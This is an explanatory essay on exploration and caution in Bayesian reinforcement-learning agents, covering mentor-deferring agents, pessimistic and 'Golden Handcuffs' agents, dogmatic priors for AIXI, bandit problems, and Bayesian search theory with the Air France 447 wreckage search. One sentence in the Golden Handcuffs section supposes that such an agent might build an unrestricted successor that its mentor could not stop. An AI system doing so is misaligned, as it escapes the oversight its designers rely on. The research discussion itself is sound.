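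The theorem does not apply to the Bayes-optimal agent, because that agent is not asymptotically optimal. As in the corridor world, it may stop exploring once another attempt seems unlikely to make up for the reward it would give up. This is the central fault of Bayes-optimal agents according to the case for adding exploration, but Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable, given what the alternative leads to.

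### Exploring through a mentor

Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor can be a person or an existing program. It does not have to be good at the task, but the designer has to trust it not to do whatever the designer fears.

Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to policies the mentor might be following. On each step it estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. When it chooses for itself, it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The formula for the probability of deferring is nearly the same as Inq's formula for exploring, but Inq follows the most informative plan it can find, whereas Mentee learns only from what the mentor happens to do.

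Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. The conditions are the same as for Inq, except that those on the prior now cover the mentor's policy as well as the environment. As in the proof for Inq, the information left to gain runs out. By then Mentee can predict what following the mentor would earn, and it would switch to the mentor's policy if its own earned less.

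This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Cohen and colleagues say that Mentee has no overall guarantee of safety, since it can still walk into a trap while exploiting if its beliefs are wrong. The performance guarantee would not reflect the accident, because it also compares values from the agent's current position, and in a trap the mentor would do no better. Plaut and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work with mentors.

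The experiment used AIXIjs with a 10×10 maze in which traps gave a reward of −30 forever. Each tile had a 20% chance of holding a trap and, if it was at least five moves from the start, a 20% chance of holding a dispenser. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee got more reward on average than the mentor and the three asymptotically optimal agents (BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling), which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

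The comparison again leaves out a plain Bayes-optimal agent. All the agents initially considered a trap and a dispenser equally likely on each tile. A dispenser gave an average reward of 0.75 per step, so if waiting gives about zero, an agent that maximises expected reward should stay off any tile where a trap is more than one-fortieth as likely as a dispenser. Such an agent would probably have stayed off every unknown tile, avoiding the traps but finding no dispensers. The mentor's real contribution is therefore to show the agent which tiles are worth entering.

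### Acting on the worst plausible hypothesis

A mentor makes the agent's exploration safer, but not its other actions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, also change how the agent chooses those. Their agent ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then finds each policy's lowest value under any of these hypotheses and follows the policy for which that value is highest.

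Suppose that an untried tile is empty with probability 88%, a prize with probability 10% and a trap with probability 2%. At β = 0.95 the agent keeps only the first two hypotheses, and entering looks no worse than waiting. At β = 0.99 it also keeps the trap, so it stays out, even if the prize gave a reward of a million per step. A Bayes-optimal agent would enter, since the expected gain from a prize (101 × 0.10) is far more than the expected loss from a trap (9 × 0.02).

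Pessimism does not always prevent exploration. In the standard maze, waiting forever gives a reward of −1 at every step under every hypothesis, whereas searching all the tiles finds the dispenser wherever it is. A pessimistic agent that can plan far enough ahead would therefore search. It holds back when exploring could leave it worse off than keeping what it already has.

This agent also has a mentor. To decide whether to defer, it draws one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs, and it defers if the mentor would do sufficiently better there than the agent's own worst case. In the limit it does at least as well as the mentor, and it defers less and less often. It can also do better than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin between an action with reward 1 and another with reward 0.5, the agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time.

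The main safety result is that, with a high enough β, the agent will probably never cause any given event unless the mentor has already caused it. As in the incapacitation theorem, the proof uses a hypothesis that matches the true environment until the event happens, but this one then predicts zero reward forever instead of high reward. No evidence can count against this hypothesis until the event happens, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always keeps it. Causing the event therefore has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The designer does not have to know which events are dangerous or how to describe them, but the hypothesis class must include such a hypothesis for each event.

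The probability of failure is at most (1−β)/(c·w), where w is the prior probability of the true environment and c is the ratio of the hostile copy's prior probability to w. If w is 1/1,000 and c is 1/100, β must be at least 99.99999% for this bound to guarantee a risk of at most 1%. With β that high, the agent takes almost every conceivable disaster into account.

Cohen and Hutter list the agent's drawbacks. It doesn't explore on its own initiative, its calculations are feasible only for very simple hypothesis classes, and its performance guarantee holds only in the limit. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experimental finding that extreme pessimism, where the agent always assumes the worst, did more harm than good.

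### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect from an agent that maximises ordinary expected reward. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and much to lose. Suppose its current routine has an expected reward of 0.8, and a new action leads to a permanent reward of 1 with probability 99.9% and −L with probability 0.1%. If L is 1,000, the new action's expected reward is about zero, so the agent declines it.

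A mentor takes over whenever the agent estimates its future value at −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random times so the agent can learn from them. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's shortfall against the best of several mentors becomes negligible on almost all steps, and they give a rate, which Cohen and Hutter could not. They also prove that the agent's own policy is never the first to cause an event that a short program can recognise, if L is large enough. Each extra bit in that program doubles the L required.

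The random takeovers become rare only slowly. With γ = 0.99, the schedule in their theorem works out like this:

| Step | Chance of starting a takeover | Length of takeover | Share of steps the mentor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |

A person could not do this job, though a trusted program might. Other schedules may work better in practice, but Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments, and their agent is uncomputable. Because it treats good and bad novelties alike, the agent may be unable to achieve results that none of its mentors can. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor could then be unable to stop that successor.

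### What caution costs

In many environments, an agent can recover from any mistake. These include the standard maze, and games and simulators that restart after a failure. Limiting exploration in these environments only delays learning. Designers can also make early mistakes recoverable, as Cohen and colleagues say parents do when they let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck. Plaut and colleagues reply that a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations after it leaves the laboratory, and that a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

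They also show why an agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, so no way of exploring can guarantee a good result. Their own agent, which is not Bayesian, asks a mentor whenever its situation is too far from those it has seen. As the number of steps grows, its average loss per step and the share of steps on which it asks a question both approach zero. But the bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten.

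A mentor may also be too expensive or unavailable. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without one, again not Bayesian, that can always decline to act and receive zero. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with distance from familiar situations. They prove that if extreme situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. Their cautious algorithm acts only in situations close to those it knows, and its average loss per step goes to zero when situations come from a fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee this, and Liaw and Plaut conclude that the agent can only keep declining.

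A cautious agent can also miss good options. If p is 1% and q is 2%, entering the untried tile gains 0.83 per step on average, and a pessimist that keeps the trap among its hypotheses gives that up. When p and q are real frequencies, this wastes expected reward just as unnecessary exploration does. Extra caution makes more sense when they are guesses, because an agent that underestimates q may get stuck in the trap, unable to use what it has learned. But an agent that stays out learns nothing about p, so without a mentor or some other source of evidence, it may never correct its excess caution.

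## Whether probability on every location keeps an agent exploring

Because Bayes' rule can never raise a hypothesis's weight from zero, Aslanides requires on the AIXIjs website that every prior weight lie strictly between 0 and 1. This is Cromwell's rule, named after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The rule does not guarantee that an agent keeps exploring, even though no location ever looks impossible to the agent.

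In the standard maze this is nearly true, because the agent gives up almost nothing by searching until it finds the dispenser. The rule is not enough when the agent would lose something by leaving, or when one discovery changes what it believes about every other tile.

### How much probability is enough

Suppose an agent earns r on every step where it stands. The tile next to it pays R on every step with probability w, and otherwise pays nothing. One visit shows which is the case. If the tile is empty, the agent steps back, having lost r. Under geometric discounting, the visit is worthwhile when

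w > r(1−γ) / (R − γr).

With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the limits are:

| Reward per step for staying | Probability needed to make a visit worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0 | any above zero |
| 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50% |

An agent that earns 0.9 and gives the neighbouring tile a 5% chance obeys Cromwell's rule. It still never visits that tile because, as in the corridor world, nothing it sees while staying can change the 5%.

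### What one tile implies about another

The individual probabilities of the tiles also leave out how the tiles are related. For example, many hypothesis classes assign each of four tiles a 25% chance of holding a dispenser that always gives a reward. The table shows the probability that a second tile holds a dispenser after the agent has visited the first.

| Hypothesis class | After a payout | After an empty visit |
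|---|---|---|
| Exactly one tile has a dispenser | 0 | 33% |
| Each tile is independent of the others | 25% | 25% |
| Either all four tiles have one or none does | 100% | 0 |

In the last class, a single visit ends the exploration whatever the agent finds. With exactly one dispenser, the agent has more reason to go on after an empty visit and stops after a payout. The agent remains as uncertain about the second tile as it was before the visit only when the tiles are independent.

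AIXIjs includes the first two kinds of class: the one-dispenser class of the running example, and the independent-tile class, in which the agent also has to learn the layout and the payout probabilities.

### Independent tiles

In the second class, the agent keeps a tally for each tile. Wall readings are reliable, so one reading settles whether a neighbouring tile is a wall. A tile that is not a wall starts with one imaginary payout and one imaginary empty visit. (Statisticians call this a Laplace prior, and the general model a Dirichlet model.) After s payouts in n visits, the agent's estimate of the chance that the next visit pays is

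(s + 1) / (n + 2).

A tile that has been empty n times therefore still has a 1/(n+2) probability of giving a reward on the next visit. Aslanides describes this as the probability that the tile is a dispenser, because his model represents an unreliable dispenser as a blend of an empty tile and one that always gives a reward. The probability never reaches zero and falls much more slowly than in the one-dispenser class. The next table shows this probability after different numbers of empty visits, as a share of the probability for an untried tile.

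| Empty visits | One dispenser, θ = 0.75 | Independent tiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 17% |

The agent in the one-dispenser class knows that a dispenser rewards three visits in four, so four failures at a tile are strong evidence that the dispenser isn't there. The agent with independent tiles has to allow for dispensers that seldom give a reward, and ten unrewarded visits are quite compatible with a dispenser that rewards one visit in twenty.

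The second class also initially gives each tile a 50% chance of producing a reward, compared with 1.5% in the one-dispenser class with 50 possible locations. An agent that models 50 tiles independently would expect 25 rewards from visiting each once, but it would get 0.75 on average in a maze with one dispenser.

Allowing that any tile might pay can lead the agent to leave a dispenser it has just found. If its first visit to the right tile pays, its estimate for that tile rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If the second step there is empty, which happens a quarter of the time, the estimate falls back to 1/2, the same as for an untried tile next door. The agent then expects to lose nothing by trying the neighbour, which might turn out to be better. An agent in the one-dispenser class would stay through any number of empty steps, because it knows that no other tile pays.

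### Two accounts of the same comparison

Aslanides tested the reward-maximising agent with both classes in the standard maze. With one dispenser, some runs found it early, some late, and others may have wandered for all 200 steps without finding it. With independent tiles, the agent visited considerably more of the maze on average. Aslanides and colleagues report the same, and add that exploration effectively stopped at around step 150 in both classes. The agent with independent tiles therefore stopped exploring even though every tile still had a positive probability of dispensing reward.

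The two works contradict each other about reward. The agent does considerably worse with independent tiles according to the thesis, but significantly better according to the conference paper. They also differ on the spread between runs, which is smaller with independent tiles in the thesis and eventually larger in the paper. Both give their average rewards only as curves.

The stated settings do not account for this. They are the same in both works except for the penalty for hitting a wall. The paper's penalty is larger, which could only hurt the agent that starts without a map, yet that agent does better in the paper. The paper does not specify the layout of its maze, so the maze could differ from the one in the thesis, but the omission is not evidence that it does.

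Both explanations start from the fact that independent tiles give the agent less prior information. According to the thesis, this makes the maze harder to learn and the agent more inclined to leave the only dispenser. According to the paper, it makes the agent more inclined to explore and less likely to get stuck on a mediocre option. The thesis's explanation fits the experiment better because, with only one dispenser, the agent has no mediocre option to get stuck on and can only lose reward by leaving to look for a better one.

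The paper's result could still be right. The planner has to detect from 600 noisy simulations that untried tiles are better than tried ones. In the one-dispenser class with 50 tiles, the expected reward for a step is about 0.5 on an untried tile and −0.6 on a tile with one empty visit. With independent tiles, the values are 49.5 and 32.7. This gap is about fifteen times as large, which may help the agent search in a more orderly way and reach the dispenser sooner. Independent tiles would then make the dispenser easier to find but harder to stay on, and the net effect on reward could depend on where the dispenser is. This is a conjecture that only a new run of both set-ups could test. Until then, there is little support for claiming that independent tiles either raise or lower reward.

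### Settling for a worse dispenser

In a maze with several dispensers, an agent may earn more by leaving the one it has found. The agent that settled for a poor dispenser in the 20×20 maze of Aslanides and colleagues was using independent tiles, so it had not ruled out the location of the better one. But to look for it, the agent would have had to give up the reward it was already getting. Suppose its current dispenser gives a reward half the time, so that staying earns 49.5 per step, and the nearest untried tile is four steps away. Over six steps, staying earns 297. Walking loses 3 on the way, and even if the agent were certain that the new tile gave a reward every time, the last three steps would earn 300, which also makes 297 in total. If the agent has any doubt about the new tile, it expects to earn less by walking than by staying.

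That calculation uses the default six-step planning horizon, so the planner may be more responsible than the prior for the agent settling too early. The run is also a single illustration, with no count of how often this happened. Testing whether an agent that plans perfectly would also settle requires a problem small enough to solve exactly.

### Rothschild's two-armed bandit

The economist Michael Rothschild studied such a problem in *A Two-Armed Bandit Theory of Market Pricing* (1974). A shop can charge one of two prices but does not know how likely a customer is to buy at each. It learns from its own sales and maximises expected discounted profit, with no limit on its ability to calculate. Rothschild proved that the shop has a nonzero probability of settling permanently on the less profitable price. Two shops with the same beliefs and the same customers can therefore end up charging different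 prices, which is what he wanted to explain.

A simpler case shows how this happens. The agent knows that lever A pays 0.5 on every pull. Lever B pays 1 either 75% of the time or 25% of the time, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Each payout from B triples the odds that B is the 75% kind, and each failure divides them by three. Pulling A reveals nothing about B.

With γ = 0.99, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls B until the failures outnumber the payouts by four, and then switches to A. The odds against B are then 81 to 1, so the chance that B is good is still 1.2%. That is too small to justify another pull, and without more pulls of B it never changes.

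If B is the good lever, the probability that failures ever get four ahead of successes is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. So about 1.2% of perfectly rational agents abandon the better lever permanently. A less patient agent gives up sooner and makes the mistake more often.

Monica Brezzi and Tze Leung Lai generalised the result to any finite number of levers and a wide range of priors in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (2000). The optimal agent eventually uses only one lever, and with positive probability it is not the best one. This happens because the agent's own choices determine what data it gets, which is what "endogenous" means in the title.

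The lever example is stronger evidence against the claim than the maze. The levers contain no traps, nobody designed the prior to mislead the agent, and the planning is exact. The example also requires much less than Orseau's theorem, which covers agents that consider all computable environments. But the damage is small. The agent makes the best possible use of its beliefs, and it keeps the good lever in 80 cases out of 81.

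### The dogmatic prior

A badly chosen prior can do far more damage. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a prior can give positive weight to every computable environment and still make AIXI follow almost any policy the prior's designer chooses. They call this a dogmatic prior. Rewards again lie between 0 and 1, with values scaled to the same range.

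The theorem states that for any computable policy π, ordinary universal mixture ξ and small ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ under which the action π prescribes is the only optimal one. This holds as long as the agent has followed π so far and π's value under ξ from that point on is above ε.

The proof constructs this mixture:

1. Define a hostile environment ν. While the agent follows π, ν produces percepts with exactly the same probabilities as ξ. After the first departure from π, it gives a reward of 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
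2. Let ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. Because ξ is part of the new mixture, every computable environment keeps a positive weight. (The weights add up to less than one, which the theory permits.)
3. While the agent follows π, both parts predict every percept equally well. Their relative weights stay at 1 to ε whatever happens. With ε = 0.01, the agent is always 99% sure that leaving π leads to hell.
4. Following π is worth the same under both parts, and by assumption that is more than ε.
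5. Any other action is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Under the new mixture it is therefore worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. The agent follows π.

With ε = 0.01, an agent whose routine earns 0.02 per step will refuse an action that, under the ordinary mixture, is certain to earn 1 per step forever. The agent abandons its routine only when it expects the routine to earn almost nothing, since abandoning it then risks very little.

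The original construction needs a hypothesis class that contains the mixture itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* removes this condition by giving every environment its own hostile twin, which receives nearly all of the environment's previous weight. The thesis then shows that a dogmatic prior can keep an agent on any lever with a non-zero expected reward. In a task that pays 1 for each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

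Leike and Hutter also describe a prior that leaves the agent with no preference between actions. Suppose the agent has two actions and cares only about its first m steps. The prior puts a string of m random bits in front of every program, and each bit determines whether the program receives the agent's action or the opposite one. Because the agent averages over all such strings, its actions make no difference to what it expects. Every policy is then optimal, including standing still, even though the agent gives every computable environment some weight.

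These results do not cover every hypothesis class, because the threat works only if the class contains environments from which the agent cannot recover. The class for the standard one-dispenser maze contains no such environment, so no choice of weights over the dispenser's location could make its agent act to avoid hell. Leike's thesis also notes an exception for classes of ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can always get back to any state. There a Bayes-optimal agent learns to act optimally if its effective horizon grows without limit. Rothschild's shop can always change its price back, but its discounting keeps the effective horizon fixed, so it falls outside this exception.

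### Why data correct a predictor but not an agent

A bad prior is a much smaller problem for a system that only predicts. Leike and Hutter contrast AIXI with Solomonoff's method of predicting a sequence of bits. If the sequence is computable, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence. That length depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds only a constant number of errors.

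A predictor sees the next bit whatever it expected, so it keeps getting evidence that can correct its prior. Suppose it starts with odds of a million to one against the truth, and each observation is twice as likely under the true hypothesis as under its rival. After 20 observations the odds are about even, and after 40 they are about a million to one in favour. An agent that avoids a tile gets no observations from it. Everything the agent sees elsewhere is equally likely whether the tile is safe or not, so odds of a million to one against the tile being safe never change.

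The agent also can't notice its mistake, because an agent with a dogmatic prior can be right about everything that happens to it and wrong only about what would happen if it acted differently.

The guarantee for predictors is also limited, because the constant number of errors it permits can be larger than the number of predictions a system will ever make. That number is negligible only over an unlimited sequence. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer, in bits, than the number of predictions the system will make, the theorem allows every prediction to be wrong.

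### The agent that stays in its corner

Aslanides reproduced the effect in the maze. He gave the agent a hypothesis class and a prior under which the tiles next to its starting corner were very probably, but not certainly, traps. A trap would give a reward of −5 on every later step, while waiting in the corner gave −1. The maze contained no traps, but the agent stayed in its corner for the whole simulation and never received a positive reward.

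How strong the fear has to be depends on what the agent expects to gain by leaving. Let q be the probability of a trap and x the average reward per step if there is none. Waiting is better when

−5q + (1−q)x < −1, or q > (x+1)/(x+5).

If the agent could count on reaching a dispenser and earning about 75 per step, q would have to exceed 95% to stop it from exploring. If its planner covers only the first few steps of a search, worth perhaps 0.5 each, a q of 27% is enough. When the reward lies beyond the planning horizon, a small fear can therefore stop exploration just as a dogmatic belief would.

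The demonstration confirms that the mechanism also works outside the theorem's setting of all computable environments. Aslanides chose the prior to produce the failure, so the demonstration does not show how often an ordinary prior would produce it. The same behaviour would be sensible if the traps were real, and the agent cannot tell from inside the corner whether they are.

### What makes a prior reasonable

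AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, but a program's length depends on the universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Choosing this machine is much like choosing a programming language. A natural choice might exclude dogmatic priors, and Leike's thesis describes Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find one. Müller looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily each can simulate the others, but no such distribution exists.

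Another suggestion is to accept only machines with a short translator to and from some agreed reference machine. Such a machine could not give very short programs to bizarre environments. The thesis objects that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Its figures for the dogmatic prior also suggest that limiting translator length would do little to exclude one of the most harmful dogmas, the one whose policy π is "stand still". Running an ordinary program on the dogmatic machine takes only −log₂ ε extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction needs roughly enough bits to describe the reference machine, ε and π, and "stand still" has a very short description.

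Leike's thesis also mentions symmetric priors, under which an agent that acts at random has a value of exactly 1/2. One way to get such a prior is to give every environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which each reward r becomes 1−r. The mirror image of "leaving π leads to hell" is "leaving π leads to a reward of 1 for ever". With equal weights, the two cancel out, and leaving π is worth about 1/2. This removes the worst effect of a dogmatic prior, because the agent would abandon a routine that earned 0.02, but it might still keep one that earned 0.6 without ever looking for something better.

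More recent work has moved away from the search for one natural prior. Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent (2026) has a prior that makes it distrust anything new, much as a dogmatic prior does. It doesn't end up like the agent in the corner because its mentors take over and produce observations that it would never have collected by itself.

The 2025 language-model experiments by Rentschler and Roberts and by Jiang and colleagues suggest that the prior can come from the mix of training tasks instead. Such a prior is reasonable to the extent that those tasks resemble the ones the agent will meet later. We can then investigate how often untried options turn out well or badly in practice, rather than argue about programming languages. But training can also instil a dogma. If every training maze punished the agent for leaving its corner, the trained agent would probably stay in the corner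 of a harmless maze too, and it would see no evidence there that the rules had changed.

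## What noisy observations do to the search

A bad prior can keep an agent away from the evidence that would correct it. With noise the agent does collect the evidence, but it learns little from each visit, so it takes longer to rule a tile out and may leave the right tile by mistake. (Noise can also attract an agent that seeks surprise, as it does the Shannon agent, but a reward maximiser doesn't have that problem.)

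### Repeated visits to one tile

Suppose a tile has probability w and the agent visits it n times without a payout. The update is the same as for a single visit, with (1−θ)^n, the chance of n failures in a row on the dispenser's tile, in place of 1−θ. The tile's probability is now

w(1−θ)^n / (1 − w + w(1−θ)^n).

Each empty visit to a tile multiplies its odds by 1−θ, so after n empty visits its odds are the prior odds times (1−θ)ⁿ. The table gives the number of empty visits needed to bring a tile's probability below 1%.

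| Payout probability θ | Starting from 0.5 | Starting from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 44 | 65 |
| 0.01 | 458 | 676 |

At θ = 0.75, an agent that starts 90% sure of the wrong tile needs only one more visit than an agent that starts 50% sure. Lowering θ to 0.1 makes the search of that one tile at least eleven times as long.

Aslanides also says that, at θ = 0.75, four steps are enough to be more than 99% sure that a tile is not the dispenser. That is right for a tile that starts with a 50% probability of being the dispenser. In a maze with 50 equally likely tiles, each starts at 2%, and a single empty visit lowers that to 0.5%.

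Elsewhere the thesis gives the tile's posterior after t empty steps as (1−θ)^t. This is only the likelihood, the chance of t failures in a row if the dispenser is there. Before the first visit it equals 1, but the tile's actual probability is 2%. The error does not affect the surrounding argument, because both expressions eventually shrink by the same factor at each step and neither ever reaches zero.

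At θ = 0.1, a working dispenser has just under a 1% chance of giving nothing in 44 visits. An agent that leaves after 44 empty visits will therefore sometimes leave the right tile, and it can correct the mistake only by coming back.

### Where to look next

Search theory is the mathematics of finding a hidden object when a look can miss it. Bernard Koopman published some of its founding papers in 1956. In its basic problem, an object is in one of several boxes. A look in box j takes time t_j, and finds the object with probability q_j if it is there, so q_j plays the part of θ. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, credits the solution to David Blackwell, whose result appeared in a 1964 report by Matula, and independently to Black in 1965. The searcher should always look next in the box with the highest value of

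p_j q_j / t_j,

where p_j is the current probability of box j, after all the failed looks so far. This is the chance of success per unit of time.

Suppose there are two locations with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and every look takes the same time. At θ = 0.75, one failure cuts the first location's relative weight from 0.6 to 0.15, so the searcher switches to the second. At θ = 0.1, one failure cuts the weight only to 0.54, and the searcher switches after four failures, when the weight has fallen to 0.394. At θ = 0.01, it switches after 41. In all three cases, the searcher alternates between the two locations after the first switch. The noisier the looks, the longer the searcher stays with its initial favourite, because each failure is weaker evidence against it.

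Swapping two successive looks in different boxes shows why the rule works. Suppose look A succeeds with probability a and takes time s, while look B succeeds with probability b and takes time t. Putting A first delays success by s if B would have succeeded, so the expected delay is b × s. Putting B first gives an expected delay of a × t. A should therefore go first if a/s is greater than b/t. Each failure lowers a box's ratio, so sorting all the looks from highest ratio to lowest never puts the second look in a box ahead of the first.

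This proof relies on several conditions:

- The object stays where it is, in exactly one of the boxes.
- Looks succeed or fail independently, and there are no false alarms.
- The searcher knows the detection probabilities.
- The time a look takes does not depend on where the searcher looked before.
- The aim is to find the object in the shortest time on average.

The third condition is less demanding than it seems. If all the boxes are alike, the best order is to search each in turn and then start again, whatever the detection probability, so an agent with the wrong θ still searches in the best order unless it assumes that θ is 1. In the example with two locations, a searcher that believes θ is 0.75 when it is 0.1 leaves the first location three looks too early. It needs 19.4 looks on average to find the object, compared with 19.1 in the best order.

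### When looking elsewhere means travelling

The fourth condition fails for any agent that has to walk. Suppose θ = 1 and the dispenser is equally likely to be on any of four tiles in a corridor. One tile is four steps to the agent's left, and the others are five, six and seven steps to its right. If the time for a look is the time spent walking to the tile, the left tile has the highest ratio because it is nearest. But the agent takes 11.5 steps on average to find the dispenser if it goes left first, because three times out of four it has to walk back, and only 9 if it goes right first. The rule scores each tile separately, so it doesn't account for the other two right-hand tiles being only one and two steps beyond the nearest one.

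No better score of this type can fully solve the problem. *Multi-token Markov Game with Switching Costs* (2021) proves, for a general class of such choices, that even a constant switching cost rules out an optimal index. An index is a score for each option that depends only on that option's state and whether it is the one in use. Designers therefore use the classical rule as an approximation. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (2026), which describes a search method for robots, proves the rule optimal when every view has a fixed cost. Its robot recalculates the ratios from its current position after every view. The paper calls this a greedy heuristic because the cost of a view depends on where the robot is.

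*Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) studies how a robot can maximize its chance of finding a target within a fixed time. That chance depends only on how many looks each location gets, not on their order. The robot should therefore do all its looking at a location in one visit and take the shortest route between locations. When travel is free, by contrast, the classical rule has the searcher alternate between locations.

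Choosing which locations to include remains difficult. Earlier researchers had shown that versions of the problem are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of locations grows. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when all the locations lie on a line and the route is obvious. The difficulty then comes from differences in how long each location takes to search, not from travel. When search times differ, choosing the best set of locations to search in a fixed amount of time is as hard as choosing which items to pack in a knapsack of limited size.

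An agent in the maze collects reward from the moment it finds the dispenser, so finding it earlier is better, even when there is time left before the deadline. The order in which it searches the tiles therefore matters, and returning to a tile can be worthwhile. The agent also checks every tile it walks over. Noise makes the search longer, but it also makes retracing steps less wasteful. At θ = 1, walking back out of a dead end is a waste because the agent has already ruled out those tiles. At θ = 0.1, a tile that the agent has tried once is still 90% as likely to hold the dispenser as an untried one, so walking back is nearly as useful as searching untried tiles.

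### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The wreckage had to lie within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last known position. After failed searches in 2009 and 2010, the French accident investigators, the BEA, asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreckage most likely was. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method.

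They represented the possible locations as 75,000 points. For each failed search, they estimated the probability that it would have found the wreck had it been at each point, multiplied that point's weight by one minus that probability, and rescaled the weights. This is the same update as in the maze, except that θ varies from place to place.

Those probabilities were difficult to estimate. Both flight recorders had carried beacons that should have sent out sound signals under water, and two ships had listened for them for 31 days. The analysts put the chance of hearing a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 90%, and the chance of a beacon surviving the crash at 80%. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they survived or failed together, it was 72%. The analysts gave the second case three times as much weight as the first and arrived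 at 77%. Every point the ships had covered therefore kept only 23% of its weight.

The ships had covered the crash site. The analysts had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map assuming both had failed. The wreck turned out to be in a high-probability area of that map. The 2011 search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck within a week. When the BEA later connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, the beacon gave no signal. Stone and colleagues conclude that both beacons had probably failed.

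Detecting no signal in a searched area is evidence that the beacons have failed, as well as evidence that they are elsewhere. In the AF 447 search, the analysts' figures gave a 16% chance that both beacons had failed before the search began. If the ships had covered every possible location, detecting nothing would have raised that chance to about 70%. They covered only part of the area, so the actual increase would have been smaller. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, agrees that a single calculation covering both the beacons and the location would have been better than two separate maps.

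The case also shows that the formula for repeated visits can go wrong, because it assumes that failures are independent. In the analysts' second case, the beacons survive or fail together, and one pass over the wreck has a 28% chance of detecting nothing. If passes were independent, the chance that three would all detect nothing would be about 2%. But a dead beacon is silent on every pass, so the true figure is just over 20%, and more passes cannot bring it below 20%. A searcher who treats the passes as independent will become far too sure that the wreck is elsewhere. The remedy is to change the method, as the BEA did when it used sonar to look for the wreckage itself.

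The analysts were more careful with the search for floating debris. Aircraft and ships had found nothing for almost six days, which seemed implausible if the search had been working as intended. The analysts therefore allowed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for unknown reasons, so the failure to find debris could reduce any point's weight by at most 30% before rescaling.

Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would have missed the wreck if they had treated the area the ships covered as clear. In the maze, this would be like assuming that θ = 1. He gives the credit to the people who chose sensible assumptions rather than to the Bayesian method, and suggests that the earlier searches may have differed more in information than in technique. Stone and colleagues claim that a Bayesian approach could have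 found the wreck up to a year sooner. One search cannot settle whether they are right, but it is good evidence that θ should be estimated as carefully as the prior.

### Evidence too weak to matter alone

In the searches so far, one success ends the search. Noisy evidence is weak, whether it favors a location or counts against it. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and the agent gives the first door a probability of 0.7. Before it chooses, it can buy signals, each of which independently points to the correct door 60% of the time. A signal that points to the second door multiplies the odds on the first by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The first door's probability falls to 0.61 after one such signal, 0.51 after two, and 0.41 after three.

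An agent that buys only one or two signals will choose the first door whatever they indicate, so the signals are worth nothing to it. If it buys three, all three point to the other door 11% of the time. The agent then switches, because the other door has a 59% chance of being right and the first has 41%. Switching in these cases raises its overall chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.72, so the three signals together are worth 0.02 of the prize.

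| Signals bought together | Value, as a share of the prize | Value per signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.0067 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.0080 |
| 7 | 0.059 | 0.0084 |

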